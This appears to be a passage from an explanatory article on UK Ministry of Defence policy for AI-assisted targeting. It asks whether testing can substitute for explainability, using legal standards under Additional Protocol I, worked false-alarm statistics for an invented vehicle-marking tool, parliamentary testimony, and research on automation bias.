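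The Ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. By early December it did not appear to have published a revised version or the strategic approach promised in June. Andy Burnham has become prime minister since the letter, and Cole and Wilkinson urge the new government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency about implementation. The Ministry's internal rules already require testing, so transparency would add more.

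The public cannot read Part 2. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a training site created with the Ministry's research laboratory, describes it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit and says that public access may change. Another page, *The UK's AI Principles*, mentions a five-question primer in Part 2 and a library of past projects, with the ethical concerns they raised and the remedies people chose. The library may also be closed to the public. Outsiders can therefore see that a severe risk goes to a senior civil servant and a moderate one stays with the Army, but they cannot see the guidance that teams use to tell the two apart.

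## Whether testing can stand in for an explanation

The Ministry's rules require testing but not explanations. This is sound only if an artillery crew can act lawfully and sensibly on a mark on a screen without knowing why the software put it there. Critics doubt that a crew can, because of what the law requires, what tests can prove, and how tired, hurried people treat a machine's advice.

### What the law asks of a commander

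Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also requires weapons reviews, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The article does not mention machines or reasons.

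Much therefore depends on the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said it understood the word to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. It added that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information from all sources that is "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". A court judging an artillery officer by this standard would consider what the officer knew or could reasonably have found out before firing, not what investigators discovered a month later.

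Commanders have always relied on sources whose reasoning they could not inspect, which helps the case for testing. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares an opaque AI system to a combat assault dog. The handler cannot know the dog's reasons but knows when it will behave and when it may not. An animal psychologist who knows more about dogs in general would probably be less able to predict what this one will do. Wood concludes that people using a weapon mainly need to predict what it will do where they plan to use it, and that explanations are mostly valuable to the engineers who design it and fix its faults.

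Treating an AI tool like a trained dog would be demanding for the armed forces. A handler spends years with one dog, whereas a software update could change the artillery tool overnight. Wood wants dedicated handlers who ideally train alongside the system, but the Ministry is already short of qualified people. Wood also assumes that the targeting settings are cautious and that the system does not keep learning in the field.

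*AI, the Box, and the Black*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, raises the main legal worry, which is that a system may pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce a disastrous error. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, described to UK Parliament how this could start. If nearly all the available pictures of enemy tanks had a dark-green European background, software trained on them could learn to look for the background as well as the tank. It would score well on test pictures from the same collection and then fail in a desert. The general's remedy was to add artificial images with other backgrounds.

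An explanation might expose such a fault before anyone fired a shot. Wood would agree that this is a strong reason for developers and weapons reviewers to want one, but it is a weaker reason to give one to an officer with a minute to decide. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, argues that explanations give both users and reviewers a more concrete idea of how a system will perform. On that argument, an explanation adds to the evidence of reliability that testing provides.

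The British statement on ratification could also support an argument about what information a commander should consider. An officer can ask a scout who reports a tank what the scout saw. If the software can show in a second that it marked a vehicle because of a long pipe at the front, that is also information reasonably available, and the officer would find it hard to justify ignoring it. If the software cannot show this, the officer must still verify the target, and may have to send a second drone or wait for the vehicle to turn. If two tools perform equally well but only one gives useful reasons, the duty to take precautions in choosing weapons and methods would seem to favour that one. This argument makes an explanation one feasible way of checking a target, but not a condition of every attack.

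Verity Coyle of Amnesty International told the UK Parliament that states should ban systems that cannot adequately "predict, control or explain their effects". That is stricter than British policy, but it concerns a weapon's effects, and someone may know very well what a weapon will hit without knowing how its software picks out targets.

Lord Browne asked the Ministry whether a black box could pass an Article 36 review. Paul Lincoln, then the Ministry's second permanent secretary, told UK Parliament that people need to understand how weapons operate and the "safe and repeatable steps" they will take, and that a system has to be shown to be reliable. A neural network could be shown to be reliable even if nobody understood how it reached its answers, and Lincoln did not say whether such a system would pass.

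### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the Army tests the invented tool, which marks probable armoured vehicles in drone video, on 300 civilian vehicles in independent trials, and it marks none of them. The tool could still make false alarms. If it wrongly marked 1% of civilian vehicles, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through all 300 without a mistake. The Army can therefore say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most about 1%. To support a limit of 0.1% with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 trials without a false alarm.

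The table shows the tool's results for 1,000 vehicles in two places, assuming that the 1% is the true rate and that the tool also detects 95% of military vehicles.

| | Near the front: 200 of 1,000 are military | Quiet road: 10 of 1,000 are military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles marked | 190 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 8 | 9.9 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 96% | 49% |

The software works equally well in both places. Near the front, an officer who trusts an alert will nearly always be right. On the quiet road, about half the alerts are false, because civilian vehicles so outnumber tanks that even a 1% error rate produces about as many false alarms as there are tanks. An officer told only that the software "gets 99% of civilian vehicles right" might fire in both places.

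Firing on a 49% chance, with no other information, is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify. It also appears to conflict with the Protocol's rule that anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, even though Britain interprets that rule as covering only "substantial doubt". The treaty does not set a minimum percentage.

So the officer needs to know roughly how many of the vehicles in the area are military that day. The officer has to get this from intelligence, since neither the test report nor an explanation of a single alert contains it. A confidence score on the screen could make the officer's judgement worse, because "96% likely" would be badly wrong on the quiet road if the developers had calibrated the score on footage from the front.

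Testing is also limited because it can show the officer that about half of the alerts on the quiet road are wrong, but not which ones. A good explanation might identify a wrong alert by showing that the "gun barrel" was an irrigation pipe, but so might a second look. Suppose an analyst with separate footage confirms 90% of the military vehicles the tool has marked and wrongly confirms 5% of the civilian ones. About 95% of the confirmed alerts would then be correct, even with no explanation of why the tool marked them. This improvement depends on the analyst and the software making different mistakes, and it would shrink if both used the same blurred picture.

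Dr Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer then working at Fujitsu, made the best case for testing to the UK Parliament. He proposed measuring how often people in a simulator attack the wrong target or miss the right one, then putting the machine through the same scenarios. If the machine made fewer mistakes of both kinds, he argued, it would be unethical not to delegate authority to it. The argument is powerful because human spotters also produce false alarms, and the arithmetic of the quiet road applies to them too. James Black of RAND Europe, a research institute, added in the same session that the human mind is also a black box.

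But the comparison holds only for the scenarios in the simulator. If the Army ran all 300 trials in daylight, it has learned almost nothing about dusk. If the false-alarm rate at dusk were 5%, only about 16% of alerts on the quiet road would be correct. The trials must also be independent. If the Army filmed ten vehicles thirty times each, the result may be closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a false alarm can only support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below about 26%.

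Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its work on a Pentagon AI project, told the UK Parliament a story she had heard from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A navy pilot on a training exercise selected a dummy missile and tried to fire it. The aircraft had a simple automatic system that switched to another tube if the first was blocked, so the pilot fired a live missile instead. The system worked as designed, but it could not detect that this was an exercise. It was also very easy to explain. Knowing beforehand how it worked might have helped the pilot avoid the mistake, which is a reason to teach operators how a system works as well as how often it succeeds.

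### Whether the unpredictability can be removed

Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubts that any amount of testing will make AI fully predictable. She told Parliament that its limited predictability is "intrinsic to the technology itself". It comes partly from the models, partly from unforeseen surroundings, and partly from enemies who can manipulate a system into behaving differently. Lord Lisvane asked whether understanding the systems better would allow people to be less cautious. She replied that it was quite the contrary, because better knowledge would not remove the limits.

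Her evidence weakens the claim that a good test record is enough, but it also suggests that explanations would not solve the officer's problem, since an explanation cannot prepare anyone for a situation that nobody imagined.

Charles Ovink of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs told the UK Parliament that it was not clear that anyone had proven, effective methods for testing systems that can respond differently to the same test. Nolan objected to asking commanders to anticipate the damage from an attack when a machine will choose its exact time, place and target. The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as the parts of a system interact, so commanders would have to "predict something that is effectively unpredictable". Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher and campaigner, added in a note to the same transcript that a model can fit the noise in its data too closely.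 It then does well in the laboratory and gets worse only in the field, which misleads its buyers.

Wood argues that testing can partly stand in for an explanation. Nobody can predict exactly what a drone, or a soldier, will do in an unmapped tunnel. It is more useful to know how the drone will respond if it meets a given thing, and thorough testing can establish that for many situations. A trained handler can learn to recognise the rest as risky. Dr Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teams, took a similar view before UK Parliament. He proposed testing a system for well-defined contexts and using it in those. If its behaviour was still very unpredictable to the people in charge, he said, "we should not use it".

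The Ministry's approach is close to this. In its reply to the Lords, the UK Government relied on layers of control: testing and training before use, limits on the system and monitoring during use, and investigations and updates afterwards. Limits on where and how long a system operates reduce the number of surprises.

However, Kwik and Van Engers, two legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, point out that armed forces have strong incentives to automate complex tasks in changing and disorderly surroundings, and that these tasks require more opaque models. The least explainable systems may therefore be used in the environments that are hardest to test for.

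Monitoring in service may catch some of the failures that testing missed. Taddeo suggested running a copy of the system under controlled conditions and issuing a warning whenever the system in the field behaved too differently from the copy. She accepted that this would be expensive, and that for some weapons the warning would come too late to stop one already launched. Monitoring the tool's accuracy is harder still, because somebody has to find out what each vehicle it marked really was. That may be impossible after an artillery strike behind enemy lines, and nobody may ever learn about the tanks the tool missed.

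### Explanations under pressure

Even a correct explanation is useful only if it helps people reject bad advice. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image system produced two heat maps of a photograph of a dog. One showed which parts of the picture counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other showed the same for a transverse flute. The two maps were very similar. A glowing patch over a vehicle might likewise reassure a gunner whether the software was right or wrong.

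Experiments give some support to this worry. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), asked people online to judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and to answer questions from a law school admission test. The participants received advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were, with explanations in some conditions and without them in others. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

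Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues got a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

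Neither experiment tested military personnel, and misjudging a beer review puts no lives at risk. Soldiers have much stronger reasons to check an AI's answer, but may have only seconds to do so. If the maze results carry over, a highlighted "barrel" that a gunner can quickly compare with the picture would help more than a list of twenty weighted factors. Wood makes a similar point about combat, where a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters and a full one may take too long to read.

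Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to a military one in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), although their participants were 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short course on AI could therefore leave operators trusting it too much.

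Wood's deeper fear is that an explanation will become a "check box", so that commanders put poorly trained people in charge of a system because it appears explainable. He points to the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and killed 290 people. He blames overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication, and says a more explainable combat system would not have fixed them.

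A good test record can lead to the same complacency. Nolan said people are extremely poor at supervising machines that are usually right, because the work is so boring. She admitted that she had put a bug into her own code the week before by accepting bad advice from ChatGPT. Professor Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton told the UK Parliament that existing testing frameworks do not suit AI systems that work alongside people, partly because the frameworks cannot account for unpredictable human behaviour.

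The 300 trials in the invented example have this weakness, since they test the software without the crew. The Army could also put crews in a simulator, under time pressure, and show them some marks that it knew to be wrong. Only half the crews would see an explanation with each mark. If those crews rejected more of the wrong marks than the others did, without rejecting more of the right ones, that would justify including the explanations.
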